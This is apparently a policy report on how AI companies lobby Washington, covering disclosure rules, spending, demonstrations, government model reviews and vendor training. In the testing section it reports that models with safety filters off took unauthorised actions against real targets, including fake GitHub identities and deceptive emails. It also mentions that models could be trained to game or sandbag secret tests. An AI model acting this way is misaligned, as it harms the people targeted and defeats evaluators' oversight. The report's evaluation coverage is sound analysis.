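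Next, a mid-level career employee of the Commerce Department visits to discuss export controls, and the company's lobbyist argues for tighter ones. This isn't a lobbying contact because the visitor isn't a covered official, even though most people would call it lobbying and it is much more direct than the demonstration. The company can leave the cost out of its lobbying report unless it also used the work to prepare for a meeting with a covered official. If the visitor had worked in the White House, the same conversation would have been a lobbying contact, whatever the visitor's rank.

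The company may not know which kind of visitor it has. *OPM's New PLUM Website Facilitates LDA Reporting*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that it isn't always clear which political appointees are on levels II to V of the Executive Schedule, and that the current names of Schedule C employees have often been hard to find. Companies used to look them up in the Plum Book, a government directory of political posts, and the Office of Personnel Management has since put a directory online. A lobbyist can also ask, and the official or the official's office must answer.

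In the last case, a Senate aide who is drafting a data-centre bill asks how much electricity it takes to train a model. If the company emails the figure, the email is exempt as a written answer to a request for specific information. If an employee answers in person, that exception doesn't apply, and the answer is probably a lobbying contact because it helps the aide write legislation. An email that also proposed an amendment would probably count too, since the aide didn't ask for one. If the aide were just curious and had no bill or policy in mind, the company would have nothing to report, whether it answered in writing or in person.

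These results don't track influence very well. A career official who works out the details of an export rule could matter more to Anthropic than most Senate aides do, but only meetings with the aides have to be disclosed.

### What the companies spent

Anthropic reported spending $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, and OpenAI reported $560,000. A year later, Anthropic was spending more than four times as much and OpenAI nearly twice as much. The table compares them with Nvidia and Meta, the latter being the biggest spender among the large technology companies.

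| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | in the combined figure |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | in the combined figure |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | in the combined figure |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined | $3.9 million | $4.42 million | about $7.5 million, by a different count |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |

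The first-quarter figures come from Axios, except for Nvidia's, which comes from *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies. The Next Web reported the second-quarter figures. Meta's latest figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). It is almost the same as the $5.8 million Meta spent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so the gap is narrowing because the newcomers are spending more.

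The $7.5 million comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO reported that the three companies' combined spending had risen 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. But a 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, and the three companies' own totals add up to only $4.42 million, a difference of $1.7 million that is too large to be explained by rounding.

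The most likely explanation is that POGO added outside lobbying firms' fees to the companies' totals, which would count the fees twice. An outside firm reports what a client paid it, and the client must include the same payment in its own total. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, an online database, deals with this by using the larger of the two figures for each organisation and year. Its total for all federal lobbying in 2025 is $5.33 billion. Adding the firms' fees to the organisations' own totals would have given $6.16 billion, over 15% more.

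This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, the three companies paid outside firms the equivalent of 38% of their reported second-quarter spending, which is high but believable. Anthropic's 2025 figures have a similar mismatch. The Washington Examiner reported that it spent $1.18 million in the third quarter and $1.1 million in the fourth. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic's first-half spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in 2026, so it must have spent at least $1.18 million in the first half of 2025. These figures add up to almost $3.5 million for the year, but the usual figure is $3.1 million. Counting outside fees twice would also explain that difference.

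POGO's growth rate is probably more useful than its total. If the three companies' own reported spending also grew by 23%, together they spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter, which is still less than Meta spent alone. That estimate will be wrong if fees to outside firms grew at a different rate from the rest of the spending.

Other choices also affect the totals. Subsidiaries that are separate legal entities usually decide for themselves whether they need to register, which may be why Axios gave $2.9 million for Google in the first quarter of 2026 while Tech Oversight listed $4.1 million for its parent, Alphabet. A company can also choose to use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which covers state lobbying but fewer executive branch officials. Office overhead counts as a lobbying expense, so some of the recent growth in reported spending could be rent. A company may also report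 the whole budget of its Washington office instead of working out which part went to lobbying.

### How many people lobby on AI

In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosure data from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

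One mention of AI in a year is enough to count, so a hospital lobbyist who listed it once among a dozen Medicare items counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that the people in their count lobby on many issues, and judging by spending, AI is probably a minor one for most of them. They make up 26% of lobbyists, but the record $130 million that Bloomberg Government reported for AI lobbying in 2025 is only about 2.4% of LegiList's total for all federal lobbying. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

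The search also misses some lobbying. A company that wrote "energy infrastructure" in its report may well have been lobbying about data centres, but Tanglis and O'Grady could not tell, so they left the company out.

Some of these lobbyists work against the AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants strong copyright protection, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more than Anthropic did.

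Business still had most of the lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, and companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who worked on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 31 clients with the most lobbyists, so their Washington offices make up a small part of AI lobbying by this measure. Some lobbyists also serve several of the large developers. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

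### What the filings leave out

The largest sums that AI companies and their leaders spend on politics go to election groups and don't appear in the quarterly lobbying reports. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. It reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but other groups spend on elections without naming theirs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to both kinds of group ahead of the 2026 midterms.

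Earle's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave Public First Action a second $20 million in late July, bringing its total to $40 million. That is more than 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). On the other side, Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) found that much of Leading the Future's money came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A personal gift like Brockman's isn't counted in OpenAI's own spending. Meta planned to put $65 million into super PACs of its own.

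Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described the spending as reflecting political divisions within the industry. Groups with ties to Anthropic put $10 million into supporting Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, while Leading the Future attacked Bores, who lost.

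Lobbyists and the companies that employ them report some donations twice a year, on a separate form. It covers gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and leadership PACs (funds that politicians use to support their allies), along with payments for events in honour of covered officials. It doesn't cover gifts to independent super PACs.

State lobbying mostly falls outside the Act as well. OpenAI's state-by-state campaign could matter as much to the company as anything it does in Congress, but little of it will appear in the federal reports. They might include some of the state lobbyists' time. In an example from the U.S. House guidance, a company has to count the time its state lobbyists spend drawing up a plan with its federal lobbyists for use in federal lobbying. It doesn't have to count what it then pays to run advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives.

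A grant to a university or a think tank also stays out of the spending total unless it pays for lobbying, but a company must include the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which raised its quarterly spending from $123,000 to $420,000 between early 2025 and early 2026. Adding the coalition's spending to theirs would also count money twice.

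### Lobbying as help for lawmakers who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, seeks to explain why lobbyists spend so much of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them. This looks like wasted effort if lobbying is an attempt to change lawmakers' minds or buy their votes, as people often imagine, so the paper offers a different account.

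Hall and Deardorff start from the fact that lawmakers care about more issues than they and their staff have time to work on. A lobbyist can supply free research, draft text, and intelligence about how other members are likely to vote, which lets the lawmaker make progress on the lobbyist's issue with less effort. Hall and Deardorff compared this help to a matching grant because it is only useful if the lawmaker also puts in some work.

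Suppose a senator's aide has ten hours a week for legislation and spends four of them on an AI bill. If a company supplies an hour of useful work for every hour the aide puts in, the bill gets eight hours of work. The aide might then spend more time on the bill, because each hour achieves more, or move an hour to another issue and still get more done on the bill than before. The senator's views haven't changed in either case. The company's lobbyist does best by helping allies, because an aide to a senator who doesn't care about the bill spends no time on it for the company to match, and a senator who opposes the bill might use the company's research against it.

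If the theory is right, it doesn't mean much that a company asked for nothing at a briefing. An ally already wants to act, so the company can just provide facts that help the ally do it. Of the four visits, the one in which the aide asked about electricity comes closest to this kind of help, and the company's answer isn't a lobbying contact if it is given in writing. The Act therefore exempts some of the work that Hall and Deardorff thought made lobbying effective.

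The theory also gives a reason to worry about entirely accurate briefings. According to Sludge, academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their contacts as education. Hall and Deardorff's account suggests that part of this edge comes from having more staff and expertise to offer. Lawmakers who agree with a large developer can get much more free help than equally committed colleagues whose allies are small nonprofits.

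It probably fits AI less well than older subjects. Many lawmakers haven't decided what they think about AI, and Albright described congressional staff asking quite basic questions about it. Someone without a settled view may adopt the first clear explanation they hear, and if it comes from a company, the company has persuaded them. Anthropic also seems to expect to change some minds, since it wants its new hire to "align" House Democrats to its priorities. A list of the offices each company briefed, with each lawmaker's position beforehand, would help show how much of the work is persuading lawmakers and how much is helping allies. The quarterly reports can't show this because they identify only the House or the Senate, not individual offices.

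## Demonstrations and early access to unreleased models

OpenAI used the word "preview" in two senses when it announced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. It had "previewed" their capabilities to the US government, meaning it told officials about them before the launch. It was also starting with a "limited preview", in which a small group of partners could use the models before anyone else, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

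People use the word "preview" for four ways a company can show officials a model. In a product demonstration, officials watch the product work or try it themselves. In a confidential briefing, the company tells them what a coming model can do. With early access, an agency's own staff use the model before the public can. In pre-release testing, government or independent evaluators examine the model using tests they choose.

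| | Who chooses what officials see | Who can check it | What officials can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product demonstration | The company, unless visitors set the tasks | Anyone present, but only for the tasks they saw | Ask questions, try a rival's product, start a purchase |
| Confidential briefing | The company | Almost nobody, until the company shares the model or its evidence | Prepare for the model, or ask the company to change its plans |
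| Early access | The agency's staff, within the company's terms | The agency's staff | Use the model, and fix any problems it finds in the agency's systems |
| Pre-release testing | The evaluators | The evaluators, and others if they publish | Report problems to the developer and warn other agencies |

One visit can combine a demonstration and a briefing. For example, an employee might show a senator's aide an unreleased product and then describe the next model. The aide would then have seen evidence about the product but not about the next model.

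### Product demonstrations

Albergotti reported in July 2025 that some visitors to OpenAI's Workshop would get previews of its products. OpenAI also hoped to use the space to build enthusiasm for a hardware device that Altman wanted to release in 2026. The company decides what visitors see in a preview, but they learn more if they can type their own questions.

OpenAI held private events for officials before it had its Washington office. In early 2025 it invited some of them, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and White House technology adviser Lynne Parker, to a rented space near Capitol Hill. Altman tried to convince them that OpenAI deserved Washington's full support, according to *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just matched the performance of American models at a far lower price, which gave Altman a strong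 reason to show OpenAI's technology at its best. Fortune reported that at a Washington event that June, OpenAI promoted its o3 reasoning model, which was by then running on a secure government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

After a demonstration of a product already on sale, officials can repeat the task themselves or try it on a competitor's model. If the product is unreleased, they have to wait until its release to do this, and may recommend it to colleagues in the meantime.

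### The Mythos briefings

The best-documented briefings on an unreleased model are those Anthropic gave on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but limited it to selected customers because it considered the model "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, according to CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The model had already found thousands of major vulnerabilities, including some in web browsers and operating systems. About a week after the announcement, Anthropic confirmed that it had briefed the Trump administration on the model and its risks, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

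Amodei went to the White House on April 17. On May 7 and 8, Anthropic hosted sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies, who manage their agencies' computer systems. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reported that the sessions covered several topics but focused on defending those systems against attackers who use advanced AI. In mid-May, Anthropic executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on how well Mythos could detect vulnerabilities.

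People at these briefings could check some of what they heard, such as whether a software vulnerability existed, by asking whoever maintained the software. Anthropic also made the broader claim that AI models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding such flaws (AI Magazine's *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House*), which officials couldn't test without using the model. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May. After that, officials no longer had to rely on one company's account of how dangerous such models were.

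A company's warning about how well its model can hack also advertises the model, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos sound impressive. But much of the practical advice would be sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated, because chief information officers benefit from fixing known flaws faster.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that when the White House intervened over how Anthropic deployed Mythos, it had no specific authority to block deployment and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but the government had leverage because a refusal would have worsened an already poor relationship.

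### Early access for companies and agencies

Most of the organisations known to have used Mythos early were private. Anthropic gave them access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 partners from industries including power, water and health care.

Federal agencies wanted the model too, despite the Pentagon's supply-chain label and Trump's order against Anthropic's products. Federal judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of that order in March. Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing government use of Mythos in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider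 access. The White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and adopt new Anthropic models. These reports describe negotiations, so they don't establish which agencies got the model or when.

Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, the company announced on July 21 (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

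Early access gives officials much better evidence than a briefing does. An agency's security team can run a model on the agency's own code, count the flaws it reports and check how many are real. But early access is also a free trial. Staff who have spent a month building their work around a model may want their agency to buy it, whatever the company's reason for offering access.

### Testing by government evaluators

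The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the Commerce Department's main point of contact with AI companies for testing. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

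By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing after release, so the total may include some post-release tests.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators need to know what a model could do if someone got past its refusal to help with an attack. The model that visitors see in a showroom should refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, some of which can be on classified systems. NIST expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can decide not to fix what CAISI finds.

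Independent tests can reveal behaviour that no company would include in a demonstration. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so ordinary users would be less likely to see this behaviour. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. The researchers had not expected the models to go after real targets and could not fully explain why they did.

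### The June 2026 framework

In October 2026, four months after Trump signed an order creating a federal review of AI models, people outside the government and a few companies still didn't know which models the review covered, who had seen its rules, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raised these points in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare.

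Executive Order 14409 itself is public, as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it Trump gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

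- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Under the order, the access lasts for up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as the 30 days before release. If those partners then have the model for a few weeks, officials will have seen it well over a month before the public does. The order also bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

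Companies had a say in these terms. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing an earlier version because he worried it would hinder innovation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which reportedly sent back joint edits (Data Privacy + Security Insider).

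The White House said it finished the framework by its August deadline, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 it went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People familiar with the meetings have described some of the terms:

- The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those terms (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).
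- Developers should submit a model that is as close as possible to ready for launch, Nolan reported. This matters because a test of an early version may say little about the one that people will use.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's own employees face limits on using it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
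- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. Officials told companies that they might add them later, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

The reported definition doesn't quite match the order, which covers models based on their cyber capabilities and doesn't exempt open models. It's also unclear which trusted partners will get early access and whether they will include foreign governments (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

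Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and sued on September 1 to get them. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that models were already going through the review under rules the public couldn't examine. The government released 132 pages of records within two weeks, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

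There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them or, to avoid review, badly. Details of what the government looks for might also help a foreign attacker. These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and a White House official told Axios that the administration simply didn't intend to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Secrecy could also weaken the review, because firms that don't know the terms may decide not to take part, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

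Critics also doubt that the review is really voluntary. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Altman called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the models to everyone that day. The administration approved a wider launch on July 8. The liberal Center for American Progress regards the review as de facto licensing, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise".

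OpenAI clearly did something it would have preferred not to do. It is harder to show that it acted out of fear, since a company that sells to the government might agree to such a request just to please a good customer. The administration had little choice but to ask, because, as Just Security argued, it could not lawfully have required a licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

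All of this happened before officials finished the framework, so it shows how they handled new models without settled rules. The administration hasn't published a list of the models it has reviewed since August.

### Is the technology its own best lobbyist?

When Lehane called OpenAI's technology its "best lobbyist", he was giving a reason to open a showroom. He didn't set it out as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on three premises:

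1. Officials who make decisions about AI lack first-hand knowledge of it.
2. Using the tools gives them that knowledge.
3. Officials who know more make better policy.

If all three are true, companies do the public a service by letting officials try their products, but they also benefit themselves. Lehane said in a May 2026 interview at the new Washington office that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts, and that the government needs AI systems (Axios, 2026). An official could be much better informed after a demonstration and still not want to regulate AI companies lightly or give them contracts.

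The first premise is only partly true. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT when Lehane made the remark in 2025, most of them for free, and many congressional aides were presumably among them. Aides were less likely to have tried the most capable paid models, and almost none could have tried an unreleased one. The premise fits Mythos best, because officials had to prepare for a model that hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could use.

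The second premise is right about what a model can do. Someone who thinks AI can't write working software may change their mind after watching it do so for ten minutes. But people can't learn from a short session how often a model fails, what data the company trained it on, or how it will affect jobs. Albright described staff on Capitol Hill asking whether AI software for farming was reliable, a question that even a very good demonstration would not settle.

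### An accurate demonstration that misleads

The main objection to relying on demonstrations is that the seller picks tasks the model does successfully and leaves out the failures. This can mislead people even if everything the seller says is true.

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 benefit appeals a month and wants software to find the filing deadline in each one. At a company's office, an employee gives the model ten short, neatly typed sample files. The model finds all ten deadlines, and the visiting official checks each one against the file. The employee says, truthfully, that nobody rehearsed the demonstration and that the agency would be buying the same model.

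Suppose the model is right 99% of the time on short, typed files but only 85% of the time on long, scanned ones, where a later letter may have changed the deadline. If 30% of the agency's files are long and scanned, the model will make about 140 mistakes on the 14,000 easy files and 900 on the 6,000 hard ones. That is 1,040 wrong deadlines a month, or 5.2% of the total, and the official saw none of these mistakes.

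Both the choice of files and the small sample hide most of the problem. If the official had brought ten files picked at random from the agency's own caseload, the chance of seeing no mistakes would still have been 0.948 to the tenth power, or about 59%. The official would need 57 random files to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error, and several hundred to estimate the error rate well. Someone would also have to know the right answers beforehand, because they couldn't spot a wrong deadline just by looking at it.

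A defender of demonstrations can reply that officials can bring their own tasks instead of accepting the company's, and give the same ones to several vendors. This is a good reply when an agency is deciding what to buy. The agency in the example could use a few hundred of its own files to find out which model makes the fewest mistakes and whether any is good enough. The companies have reason to cooperate, since the one with the most reliable model would probably win the contract.

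The reply works less well at a company's office. Benefit files contain private information, so the official probably couldn't bring them there. The agency would need to run the model on its own secure systems, which goes beyond a demonstration. Comparing vendors also won't reveal a weakness that all their models share. An official can't easily compare an unreleased model with others, because only one company has it and may still change it before release.

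Demonstrations are least useful for showing dangerous behaviour. The British evaluators saw the models go after real targets only because the evaluators had given them internet access and turned off safety filters. A senator's aide can't do that at a demonstration station, and a company would have good reasons not to allow it.

The third premise is that better knowledge makes better policy. The Mythos case supports a weaker version, that learning what a model can do can lead the government to act. According to the Center for American Progress, the process that ended in the June order began with Anthropic's announcement in April. But knowing about a danger doesn't settle how much delay or government control is worth accepting to reduce it. By May the administration and the companies had all heard what Mythos could do, and they still disagreed about whether officials should have 14 days or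 90 with the next such model.

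## Training for government staff

An official who has watched a good demonstration may still not know how to use the product at work. OpenAI and Anthropic offer training alongside their government discounts.

"AI training" can mean instruction in a company's product, AI literacy or AI policy. Product courses teach people to use one company's tool. *ChatGPT for Government 101* (Petzold, Oliphant and Sperry, 2025), for example, is meant to make government workers comfortable with ChatGPT, and OpenAI lists it under "Driving Adoption". AI literacy courses teach things that apply to any company's model, such as why models sometimes make things up. AI policy courses cover what the government should do about AI, such as whether to require independent audits of developers.

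A lesson on checking ChatGPT's references also teaches AI literacy, because Claude and Gemini can produce fake references too. A vendor has good reason to teach this well, since an agency that publishes a fake reference may stop using the product. The vendor has much less reason to explain when a rival's tool would work better, or when an agency would be better off not using AI.

### Who provides the training

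OpenAI does most of its teaching through the OpenAI Academy, a website with free guides, courses and live sessions. In August 2025, the company offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1. It also promised introductory courses through the Academy and help from two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). The firms have a commercial interest of their own, since they could earn fees from agencies that struggle to fit ChatGPT into their work. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an expanded Government Academy, help for new users, advice on controlling costs, and training for staff who defend government computer systems.

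Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (October 2026) announced a programme to help agencies use Claude, based on what the company does for private customers. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software terms for the whole federal government through a programme called OneGov. Amazon's cloud business made a OneGov agreement in August 2025 that also included training, according to GSA (2025). Google and Microsoft have offered agencies their own assistants, Gemini and Copilot, through OneGov.

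Officials can also learn about AI from people who aren't selling a model. Executive Gov reported that Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced the AI Training Act to teach federal employees who buy AI about its risks and advantages. Congress passed it in 2022. In 2024, GSA and the Office of Management and Budget organised an expanded series of free training from September 4 to October 29. The series was open to anyone with a government or military email address, and its partners included Stanford and George Washington University (GSA, 2024). GSA also offers federal employees a free course, *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, on AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

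Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill in June 2025 to extend the training to more supervisors and managers. The unofficial bill tracker congress.wiki lists no progress on it since then.

The government's own courses have some practical disadvantages. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, lets anyone download its *2026 AI Training*, but the file names are dated August 2025 and OPM gives no technical help with running the files. A company can update its guide on the day it releases a new feature and send someone to explain it. An agency might therefore choose vendor training even if it would prefer a neutral teacher.

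Universities and research institutes such as GovAI can teach AI policy, and the companies want to teach it too. But a company's class is hard to tell apart from a briefing, because most of the policies it covers would affect the company.

### In the office and online

OpenAI planned from the start to train policymakers and others at its Washington office, the Workshop, Albergotti reported. But the office can reach only a tiny share of government workers. A class of 20 every working day would train about 5,000 people a year. GSA says its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, and teaching them all at that rate would take about 700 years. The office makes more sense as a place to teach small groups whose decisions matter a great deal to the company, such as agency leaders and congressional aides.

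OpenAI reaches more government staff at their agencies and online. Its job advertisement for an *Enablement Lead, Government* requires regular work at government customers' sites. The person hired will run workshops, executive briefings and "hackathons" (events where people build something quickly) for everyone from front-line staff to senior leaders.

The Academy's online community for public servants had 2,130 members, according to OpenAI Academy's *Government (United States)*. Some of its guides are for specific jobs. Two from September 2026 were for Army soldiers who maintain or drive vehicles, and one of them covered job records, shop tools and publication checks. The Academy also runs some sessions in person in Washington, but not only for officials. OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT 201 For Midterms* (2026) was a workshop for journalists covering the elections.

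Few government employees seem to have used the open online materials. A set of ready-made prompts for government IT staff, among the most popular of these materials, had 13,300 views, and the follow-up to the introductory course had about 3,000. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, so even if every view came from a different employee, the prompts would have reached little more than 1% of them. Others may have learned in sessions at their own agencies, which these counts don't include.

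The Academy also helps OpenAI sell. *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026), an OpenAI Academy livestream, explained the company's new prices and the training that came with them to government leaders. In another job advertisement, OpenAI wanted someone to produce training and other content for officials that "makes them want to be customers". The enablement lead will be responsible for how many people start and keep using the products, and will work with the sales team and Global Affairs, the department that includes OpenAI's lobbyists.

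A teacher with a sales goal can still explain accurately and clearly how to summarise a document. But OpenAI will judge the teacher partly by whether officials use ChatGPT more, and an agency might be better served if some officials used it less.

### From $1 a year to half price

The August 2025 agreement gave each participating federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1. GSA said agencies would also have unlimited use of the most advanced models for 60 days. The deal included training, such as introductory materials and guided sessions run by OpenAI or its partners.

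OpenAI said this first offer was for the executive branch. Less than a week later, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches, including Congress and the courts, for $1. FedScoop put the price of the OneGov offers at up to $1 per agency, but Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, put Anthropic's at $1 per user. At the per-user price, an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $5,000 instead of $1, which is still very little.

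On September 10, 2026, GSA and OpenAI announced a new 27-month agreement starting October 1. Agencies pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, at half the usual price, with no platform fee or minimum order. GSA (2026) opened the offer to Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments, and again included training. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said the earlier deals had let agencies try AI before a lengthy purchase, and that paying by usage was the "next logical step".

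Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that compares GSA's documents, lists further terms. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two sides will assess progress after a year. The terms also include "most-favored pricing protections", which usually means that a supplier promises not to give a similar customer a better price.

A percentage discount doesn't lock in the price, though. If OpenAI doubled its list price per token, an agency with 50% off would pay twice as much. A most-favoured-customer clause wouldn't prevent that if everyone else's price doubled too. GSA described the pricing as "stable", so the agreement may have other protections.

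### What an agency with 5,000 users would pay

OpenAI waived a platform fee that is normally $15 per user per month. Its sign-up page lists the fee only as "$15/month", but its announcement and the Academy's livestream page both give it as a per-user fee. For 5,000 users, the list fee would be $900,000 a year, or just over $2 million over the 27 months of the agreement, not counting usage charges.

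The new cost therefore depends on how much the staff use ChatGPT. The table shows the yearly cost for several made-up levels of usage, measured at list prices.

| Usage per user per month, at list price | $1 offer | New agreement | List price, with platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 | $0 | $900,000 |
| $10 | $1 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| $30 | $1 | $900,000 | $2.7 million |
| $100 | $1 | $3 million | $6.9 million |

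An agency that barely uses ChatGPT benefits from the new agreement. If an agency's staff each use $30 worth a month, its annual bill rises from $1 to $900,000, though that is still only a third of the full list price.

The change also gives OpenAI a stronger reason to offer training. Under the $1 deal, a class that persuaded staff to use ChatGPT more raised OpenAI's costs without bringing in extra money that year. Now the agency pays for every additional use. Suppose a free course raises average usage from $10 to $30 a month. The agency's yearly bill then goes up by $600,000.

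The extra usage may well be worth the money. OpenAI has also promised usage estimates and tools to control spending, and GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", which GSA has started calling AI) advises agencies to set limits and check their usage regularly. But an agency can't judge the value of a training course by how much more its staff use the product afterwards.

### Could training make agencies dependent?

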